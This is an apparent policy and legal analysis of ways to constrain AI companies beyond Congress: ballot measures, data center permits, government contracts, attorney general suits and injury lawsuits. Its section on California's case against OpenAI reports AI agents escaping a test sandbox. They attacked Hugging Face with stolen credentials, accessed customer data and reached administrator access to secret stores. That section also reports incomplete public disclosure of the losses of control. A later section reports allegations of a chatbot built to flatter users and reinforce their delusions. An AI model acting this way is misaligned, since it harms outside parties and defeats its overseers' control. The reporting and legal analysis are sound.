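Two rival bills appeared in the first days of December. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Neither these bills nor Trahan's revision would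 preempt stronger state laws.

That is a large change from the ten-year moratorium of 2025, but a floor may not survive the negotiations. The White House has wanted preemption all along, and supporters still need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Supporters may have to accept some form of ceiling in return for audits and a power to stop models. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

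At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but was unsure how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to the Utah legislature in the coming session.

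## Ballot measures, local permits and government contracts

People who want limits on AI companies sooner than Congress is likely to pass them have three options that don't require a legislature to pass a new safety law. Voters can pass a law by ballot measure, local officials can deny permits for data centers, and governments can refuse to buy AI that doesn't meet their conditions.

### How an initiative becomes law

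About half of US states let citizens put a proposed law, called an initiative, to a public vote. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, California is the only one where voters could strengthen the law this way. New York has no initiative process, and Illinois allows initiatives only for narrow changes to its constitution.

In California, a sponsor files the text of a proposed ballot measure with the attorney general, who writes an official title and summary. The sponsor then has about six months to collect signatures from registered voters. If at least 546,651 are valid, the measure goes on the November ballot, and a simple majority makes it law. The governor cannot veto it, and the legislature cannot change it without another public vote unless the measure allows that.

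Most California ballot initiatives fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives submitted since the process began in 1911. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, or about one law for every 15 attempts. In AIPI's national poll, 71% favored safety tests after hearing both sides, but unsure voters tend to vote no, so even that support might fall below a majority during a hard-fought campaign.

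Sponsors usually pay firms to collect the signatures. In 2024 this cost an average of $8.5 million per measure, or about $15 for each required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs*. The campaign can cost far more. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from a law that would have made them give drivers full employment benefits, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

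An initiative can also change the law without reaching the ballot. For about a decade, California has let sponsors withdraw a measure before the election, so they can offer to drop it if the legislature passes a bill. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a privacy initiative after the legislature hurriedly passed the California Consumer Privacy Act.

A company has good reason to make such a trade. Suppose an initiative has a 35% chance of passing and would cost the company $400 million if it passed, and that fighting it would cost $50 million. The company's expected cost is then $190 million, so it should prefer any compromise bill that costs it less. An advocate with $8.5 million to spend on signatures can therefore bargain for concessions that would cost the company much more than that.

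### The Kids AI Safety Act and OpenAI's rival measure

The California Kids AI Safety Act was planned for the November 2026 ballot but was not put to a vote. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill written by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. On 22 October the group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed the act, a ballot initiative with similar provisions. It would have banned minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*.

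In December OpenAI filed a competing measure that largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of each measure, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. If the Common Sense measure had won 55% of the vote and OpenAI's 58%, OpenAI's weaker measure would have become law and voided the stronger one, even though a majority had approved each.

The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026. The merged measure, filed by the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk as the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required companies to estimate users' ages, provide parental controls and pay for a yearly independent audit. It dropped the smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or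 materially false information.

EPIC (2026) and other groups objected that the measure limited families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own conduct. A critic quoted by LAist pointed to the two-thirds vote the legislature would need to amend it, which could prevent lawmakers from responding to new dangers. Without the clause allowing amendment by that vote, however, lawmakers would have needed voters to approve every change. The requirement that amendments "further the purposes" of the measure was a more serious restriction, because it would have given companies an argument against any change they disliked.

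OpenAI soon stopped pursuing the ballot measure. The advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) welcomed its decision on 12 February, two days after the attorney general issued the official summary. The sponsors turned to the legislature, which passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, at the end of August. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

The law is named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires an operator to alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including emotional manipulation.

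The threat of an initiative probably helped get a chatbot law enacted. Newsom signed the law 11 months after vetoing an earlier one, and OpenAI supported it. But at least seven families had sued OpenAI by March over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, so the company and the legislature were under other pressure too.

Companies also had more influence over the bill than they would have had over someone else's initiative. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the discussions. Anthropic negotiated an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18. The exemption may be reasonable, but nobody can add one to an initiative once its sponsor has begun collecting signatures.

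### Initiatives on frontier AI

Broader AI safety proposals made less progress. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, filed two initiatives in December 2025. They would have created state bodies to check that AI companies kept commitments such as releasing advanced models securely, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI discovered that Oldham's stepsister was a senior Anthropic employee and asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate. Anthropic denied any involvement and said it opposed the measures.

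Oldham withdrew the measures in late February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". He had wanted to draw attention to the issue and had never planned a serious campaign. Because he had no money to gather signatures, neither the legislature nor the companies had to fear that the measures would pass, so he had no bargaining power.

A well-funded sponsor of a California ballot measure would probably have to wait until November 2028, because the state normally votes on initiatives only in November of even-numbered years. The measure could restore the yearly audits that were cut from SB 53, or raise the law's $1 million cap on penalties. It would be a strong limit under the five-part test, because a company could neither revoke it nor persuade a friendly legislature to repeal it.

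The same durability would make mistakes hard to fix. A measure that defined frontier models by a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations might be out of date within a year of the vote. Its drafters could avoid this by letting a state agency change the threshold, while requiring another public vote to remove the audits or reduce the penalties. Congress could still override the measure, as it can any other state law.

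### How residents stop a data center

Local officials can act much sooner. If zoning rules do not allow a data center on a site, the developer must ask an elected council or county board to rezone the land or grant a special permit, usually after a public hearing. The site also needs an electricity connection, often water from a local utility, and usually an air permit for its backup generators.

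Residents can pressure officials at the hearing, challenge an approval in court, or vote the officials out. Residents have much less power where the zoning already allows data centers, because officials must generally approve a project that meets the published standards.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals combine cancellations with delays, so a $2 billion project that starts six months late adds the full $2 billion, even if the company eventually builds all of it.

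A data center project can survive a local defeat, as one did near Tucson, Arizona. In June 2025 the Pima County board voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres for a data center complex called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, also wanted Tucson to annex the site, which would have given the complex access to the city's water. Residents packed the public meetings, many of them worried about water use in a desert, and in August the city council voted unanimously against annexation. Beale then switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and kept the project outside the city. In December state regulators approved its electricity supply agreement. The residents won a concession on water but did not stop the project, and no part of the dispute concerned what an AI company might do with the computers.

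Some local bans fail in court, and others are withdrawn before a ruling. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year ban on data centers in its rural areas but rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, which generally do not include zoning.

States have a stronger legal position. TechRadar reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused construction of around 1,800 data centers until the state could audit their effects on communities, water and the electricity grid. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums early in 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing.

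### Whether permits can make models safer

Delay is expensive for developers, which gives officials bargaining power. If a developer pays 8% a year to finance a $2 billion project, a one-year delay costs $160 million before counting lost sales. That is 160 times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

Local governments cannot easily use this power to make AI models safer. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when officials demand land in return for a permit, the demand must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. The Court later applied the same rule to demands for money, and state planning laws often limit other conditions similarly. A town can therefore require a wall to block a data center's noise, but it would struggle to justify requiring tests of AI models for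 bioweapons risk.

A company could voluntarily promise such a test in a contract with the town. But the company that builds a data center often leases it to another, which may rent the computers to an AI developer, so each contract would have to include the promise. The town would also need experts to check the test, and the developer could avoid the promise by training its model somewhere else. Local officials may not ask for a test, because opponents of data centers mostly complain about the environment, noise and electricity bills.

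Officials could ask for safety terms that apply to a data center itself, such as protection against the theft of model weights, access for inspectors and a tested way to cut the power. Texas already requires large new electricity users, including data centers, to be able to reduce their consumption in a grid emergency. A state with the legal power to order a dangerous model shut down could use similar equipment to enforce the order, although copies in other data centers would keep running.

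Blocking data centers could also slow AI development by making computing power scarcer. That might give researchers more time to make models safe, but it would not require companies to use the time for testing. A company short of computing power might cut its safety research before the services that earn money. It could also build in a country with weaker oversight. For now, permits mainly affect where and how fast companies build, and what they do about water, noise and power.

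### The government as a customer

A government can impose safety terms through its purchases without regulating anyone. It can write a contract that requires a model to pass an outside test, and end the contract if the supplier breaks that requirement. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that lies about meeting an important contract term to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses. These terms are specific and enforceable, but a company can avoid them by not selling to the government.

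How much a buyer can demand depends on how much profit the supplier would lose without the contract. Suppose a state buys $100 million of AI services a year, and the supplier makes a $30 million profit on them. The supplier would pay for a $5 million yearly audit to keep the contract, but it would not delay a new model if the delay cost it $100 million. If four such states bought together, the supplier would risk losing $120 million in profit, enough to make the delay worthwhile.

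Federal law limits the terms a state can set when it buys from companies. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already regulated. A state takes less legal risk when it sets standards for the model it is buying. Because developers sell much the same model to many customers, a test required by one state can also protect people elsewhere. It would not cover a more dangerous model that the company uses only internally.

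### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the most important dispute over AI contract terms so far, the government refused limits that its supplier, Anthropic, wanted. The Pentagon had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

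In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic would not give up its two exceptions, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree. When it still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

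The designation restricts military contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic could easily survive the loss of a $200 million agreement, but many large companies do some business with the military, and they might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

The Pentagon made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

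The wording of the two laws may partly explain the different results. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American supplier. Each ruling concerned a separate designation, so Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the one that the appeals court upheld. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

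The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials, not a supplier's executives, should decide how the military uses its tools. It also does not want to depend on a company that might change or disable a model during an operation. Anthropic answers that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. It says the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, which can combine scattered data that the government may lawfully buy into a detailed picture of someone's life. It also argues that Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to deal with sabotage, not with an American company that openly disagrees about a contract.

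The Pentagon is right that a company's executives are a poor permanent check on the military. Voters cannot remove executives, and executives can change company policies, as Anthropic's did with its promise to pause. But this is mainly a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. The designation goes further, because it affects Anthropic's business with other companies and may discourage other suppliers from asking for limits. Congress could settle the question by writing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply whichever company supplies the model.

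Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, Anthropic might not have known about a breach. Claude reportedly ran in Maven, a Palantir system that helped the US military strike targets in Iran. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has little chance of enforcing limits on that use.

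### Speed, reach and fit

| | Ballot measure | Local permit | Government contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a year from filing to vote, with California's next regular chance in 2028 | One council vote can stop a project | Days to months |
| Reach | Every company the new state law covers | One site | The government's suppliers, and sometimes their customers |
| Fit to catastrophic risk | Good, since it can require tests, audits and shutdown powers | Poor, apart from site security and power cut-offs | Good for the models the government buys |
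| How a company can escape | Win in court or get Congress to override it | Build elsewhere | Stop selling to the government |

Government contracts are a faster route than ballot measures or local permits. Seven weeks passed between Hegseth's January order and the announcement that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A governor who wanted safer AI could move as quickly to require outside tests for every model the state buys, without waiting for a 2028 ballot measure. But the next governor could drop the requirement just as quickly, or demand that suppliers remove safeguards. To prevent that, the state would have to write the requirement into its purchasing law, which would need the legislature or the voters.

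## Lawsuits by attorneys general

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can try to limit an AI company by suing it on the public's behalf, without waiting for legislators or voters to pass a new law. These suits often rely on laws much older than the AI industry. California's public nuisance law dates from 1872 and its ban on unfair competition from 1933, and both are broad enough for courts to apply to new kinds of conduct. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so people worried about AI can press an elected official to sue.

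The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that "all consumer protection laws apply" to AI. At the time, he left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer. On 16 November 2026, he asked a court to order the company to take specific steps.

### California's case against OpenAI

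Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the company whose board it appoints. OpenAI has already acknowledged the July attack at the center of the case, which models carried out on Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got in partly with stolen credentials, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later said the models had accessed five customer datasets.

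Bonta also alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment that could not contain them. He alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He makes these allegations on "information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a plaintiff did not witness and must still prove. No court has ruled on them.

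According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Bonta's press release called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which sounds worse than the complaint's description because losing control of an agent does not always result in an attack on someone else.

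Some of the other incidents were serious, if the state's account is right. Agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

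California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. He says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports a further allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The lawsuit may be valuable even if Bonta loses, because it gives him a stronger way to get this evidence. Both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

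OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). These are reasons for a court to be lenient about the future, but do not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people before July.

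Bonta's suit relies on the two older laws and makes no separate claim under SB 53. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with something that a whole community is entitled to, such as a clear road or breathable air. The law suits cases like a factory whose fumes drift over a town, where no single neighbor may have lost enough to sue but everyone is worse off. Under California's standard jury instructions, the main things Bonta would have to show are:

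1. OpenAI created a harmful condition or helped create it.
2. The condition affected a considerable number of people at the same time.
3. It would reasonably disturb an ordinary person.
4. The harm outweighs the social benefit of what OpenAI was doing.
5. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Causation may be the easiest part to prove, because the agents were OpenAI's and were running in its own tests. Showing that a considerable number of people were affected will be harder, because Hugging Face is one company and it ended the attack within days. Bonta argues that the nuisance is the careless testing itself, which puts anyone with an internet connection at risk. A court can stop a nuisance before it hurts people, but it will require more than a speculative danger. The dozens of organizations that OpenAI warned could matter more here than the attack on Hugging Face.

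The benefit of the testing is also debatable. Society gains if OpenAI learns how well its models can hack before it releases them. According to IBTimes UK, the state asks the court to weigh only the value of *unsafe* testing. That value is low if OpenAI could have learned the same things on a properly isolated network. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, which suggests they were feasible. But California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later fixes to prove earlier fault.

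Courts have disagreed about extending nuisance law to whole industries. In the 1990s, many states included nuisance claims in their suits against tobacco companies. A federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim in 1997, and the industry settled before higher courts could resolve the question. Cities then brought nuisance claims against gunmakers. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the city's claim, partly because the companies' sales were lawful and led to shootings only through the acts of criminals. Congress barred most such suits against the gun industry the following year.

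Courts reached different results in the opioid cases. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its marketing of painkillers, but in 2021 the state's supreme court reversed the decision, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had helped cause a public nuisance by filling suspicious prescriptions, and the company later settled with the city for $230 million. California's state courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous.

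OpenAI's testing is more like the factory fumes than like these products. OpenAI was not selling the escaped agents, and the damage did not depend on the actions of a doctor, dealer or criminal. The objection that defeated Oklahoma is therefore weaker against California. But Congress could still end AI nuisance suits the way it ended the gun suits.

### How a misleading claim breaks the law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertisements for sugary cereals, the California Supreme Court held that a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer believed the claim and lost money.

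Suppose a company's website says, "We test dangerous models on isolated computers and watch them at all times." If the computers can reach the internet and nobody watches them at weekends, the statement is false, and an ordinary reader could not discover that. The company violates the law as soon as it publishes the statement to help its business, even if no agent ever escapes.

The case would be weaker if OpenAI had only promised "robust monitoring", since it could say that "robust" is a matter of opinion. It may also argue that its statements about safety research belong to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike used a similar defense for its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), however, the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations can count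 as commercial speech, even when the subject is controversial.

A company can avoid the deception claim by saying less, so changing how it tests may depend on the other two branches, "unlawful" and "unfair". California alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. If the state argues that this was unlawful under its computer crime statute, it will have to address the requirement that the intruder act "knowingly", because nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The "unfair" branch doesn't require proof of intent. Under one version of the test, a court weighs a practice's harm against its benefits, much as in the nuisance claim.

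### Counting the violations

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so a $1 million penalty against one defendant requires at least 400 violations, and a $100 million penalty requires at least 40,000. The law largely leaves courts to decide how to count violations, and their method affects the total more than the amount per violation does.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
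|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| People who saw a misleading claim, if 1 in 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users did | 90,000 | $225 million | $450 million |

The last row uses the complaint's figure of 900 million weekly users. The final column assumes that both defendants are responsible for every violation, but Rijo notes that the complaint does not separate the Foundation's conduct from the company's. The Foundation could reply that it ran no tests.

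Courts have accepted large violation counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted violations by the marketing materials the company circulated. After the appeal, the count was roughly 240,000. By the same reasoning, Bonta would do much better counting the people or documents that carried OpenAI's safety claims than counting the escapes. The judge must consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was, and could set a much lower penalty.

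California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to measure, because failing a test doesn't directly bring in money. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by getting a model to market sooner, or how many customers its safety claims attracted.

### What a judge could order

OpenAI could pay even a $100 million penalty and go on testing as before. An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, would take that choice away. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* describes the suit as an attempt to force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. "Use adequate safeguards" would be too vague to enforce, but if the state won, a judge could order OpenAI to:

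- test hacking abilities only on computers with no route to the internet
- keep someone on duty who can stop a test, with an automatic alert whenever an agent contacts an outside address
- warn any organization that an agent has entered within 72 hours of finding out
- keep the records of each test for five years
- pay for an independent monitor, chosen with the court's approval, who reports to the judge

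Such an order would do well on the five-part test. It is specific, the monitor can detect a breach, and the attorney general can return to court to enforce it. Only a court can change it, so OpenAI could not revoke it. The statutory fine for intentionally violating an unfair competition injunction is only up to $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. But California judges can also jail a person who refuses to do something the court has ordered until that person complies, and few executives would be willing to go to jail rather than comply.

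The order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to keep it close to the violations proved at trial. For example, a case about escaped test agents would not justify an order on bioweapons testing. The judge would also depend on experts to say when a safeguard had become obsolete, so the order would need a procedure for updating its requirements.

### How the tobacco suits became rules

Most large cases settle, and the attorney general can insist that the terms become a court order, often called a consent decree. If the company later breaks the terms, the state needs to prove only that breach, not the original case.

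The tobacco settlement shows how much attorneys general can win from an industry. Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. In November 1998, the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using cartoon characters in advertising, take down their billboards and stop aiming their marketing at children. Courts in each state then entered the terms as orders.

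Courts could enforce those orders. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for magazine advertising that reached too many teenagers, and after an appeal the company paid $17.25 million. The settlement went further than some state laws could. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly because federal law preempted the rules on cigarettes. Cigarette billboards stayed down anyway because the companies had agreed to remove them. An AI company could similarly agree to safety terms that Congress had barred a state from imposing by statute.

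Dozens of smaller tobacco manufacturers that the states had not sued also joined the settlement. The states passed laws requiring manufacturers that did not join to put money aside for future claims, so that they could not undercut the companies that had signed.

The money did less for public health than the advertising rules did. States spent most of it on other things, and because the payments depended on cigarette sales, their budgets came to benefit from smoking. California could face a similar conflict of interest with AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A settlement that required test procedures and a monitor would benefit the public more than one that consisted mainly of cash.

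### Suits over ChatGPT's effects on users

Other states have sued OpenAI mainly over its chatbot. Florida sued first, on 1 June. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

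On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence or harm themselves. They say OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by presenting the product as safe for young people. Some also want OpenAI to delete data they say it unlawfully collected from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

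OpenAI points to its parental controls and age-specific protections, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The states have yet to prove their allegations in court.

The Oklahoma objection applies more directly to these suits than to California's, because they concern a lawful product that people chose to use. The states must also show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause of the harm, rather than an existing illness or something else in a person's life. Their deception claims are probably safer, since those depend on what OpenAI told parents.

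Some of the requests go well beyond chatbots. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a demand that OpenAI not develop self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida asked in late September for a temporary order against developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Florida argued that AI leaders had in effect asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

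Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Florida order would take the assessment of safeguards away from OpenAI, but a judge would first have to decide who should approve a model and by what standard. Consumer protection law offers little guidance on either question, and no researcher can yet guarantee that a self-improving model would share human values. California's narrower complaint about test networks and monitoring would be much easier for a judge to rule on.

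### Objections to regulating by lawsuit

Companies complain that a lawsuit makes rules after the fact. A legislature can hear from everyone affected and say in advance what a company must do, while a judge hears two sides argue about one past event. OpenAI could add that California's legislature considered AI incidents in SB 53 and chose lighter duties than Bonta wants. Addressing a similar argument in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that courts may not use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has permitted, but that conduct is not permitted just because the legislature failed to prohibit it. SB 53 does not permit a company to let its agents break into other people's computers, and it leaves other laws in place. The objection is much stronger against Florida's request, which would set up something close to a licensing system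 without a vote.

The timing of some suits suggests electoral motives. The eight states sued 20 days before the November elections, in which six of them, as well as Florida, were choosing an attorney general. An ambitious official may prefer a dramatic demand to a workable one. But elections also give attorneys general a reason to act on the public's concerns, and a judge will test the evidence whatever the motive. Bonta sued 13 days after the elections, and the defendant is one of the most valuable companies in his state.

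OpenAI has a fair point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported intrusions by their models. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. More than 80 losses of control may justify suing OpenAI first. But suing the company with the most known incidents gives other companies a reason not to look for their own, as does a reporting deadline that starts at discovery. Bonta could reduce that incentive by asking for lower penalties when a company found and disclosed an incident itself.

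Four nonprofits took a more even approach in November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Unlike attorneys general, however, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they themselves lost money or property.

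Delay may be the most serious weakness. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. In Florida's suit, it took more than three months to decide which court would hear the case, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). By the time of a trial, OpenAI may have replaced every model and test network in the complaint.

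A preliminary injunction could restrict a company while a case continues. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a California government body is likely to win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that waiting would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would struggle to show that disconnecting its hacking tests from the internet would cause such harm, especially after it promised more isolated test environments itself.

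## Lawsuits by injured people, and insurance

A person injured by an AI product can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. A successful claim makes the company pay for the harm, so an unsafe design has an expected cost. That cost grows with the severity of the injury, whereas California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

### What a claimant must prove

Many private suits against AI companies allege negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm,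 *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose software that recognizes users in crisis costs a chatbot company $2 million a year and would prevent one death every two years. If courts award $10 million for each death, the software prevents an average of $5 million in losses a year, and the company is negligent if it doesn't use it. Liability makes the company pay for those losses, so buying the software saves it money.

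Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. If a claimant relies on the second test and shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which helps claimants who cannot see the company's records. But these rules cover products, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically viewed software as a service.

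Only people who have suffered a loss themselves can bring these claims. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, the California teenager the state named its chatbot law after, sue both for themselves and as their son's successors. A citizen who only fears what a new model might do can't bring such a claim. Shareholders who think a company has abandoned its mission must sue under company law instead.

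### The suits over chatbots

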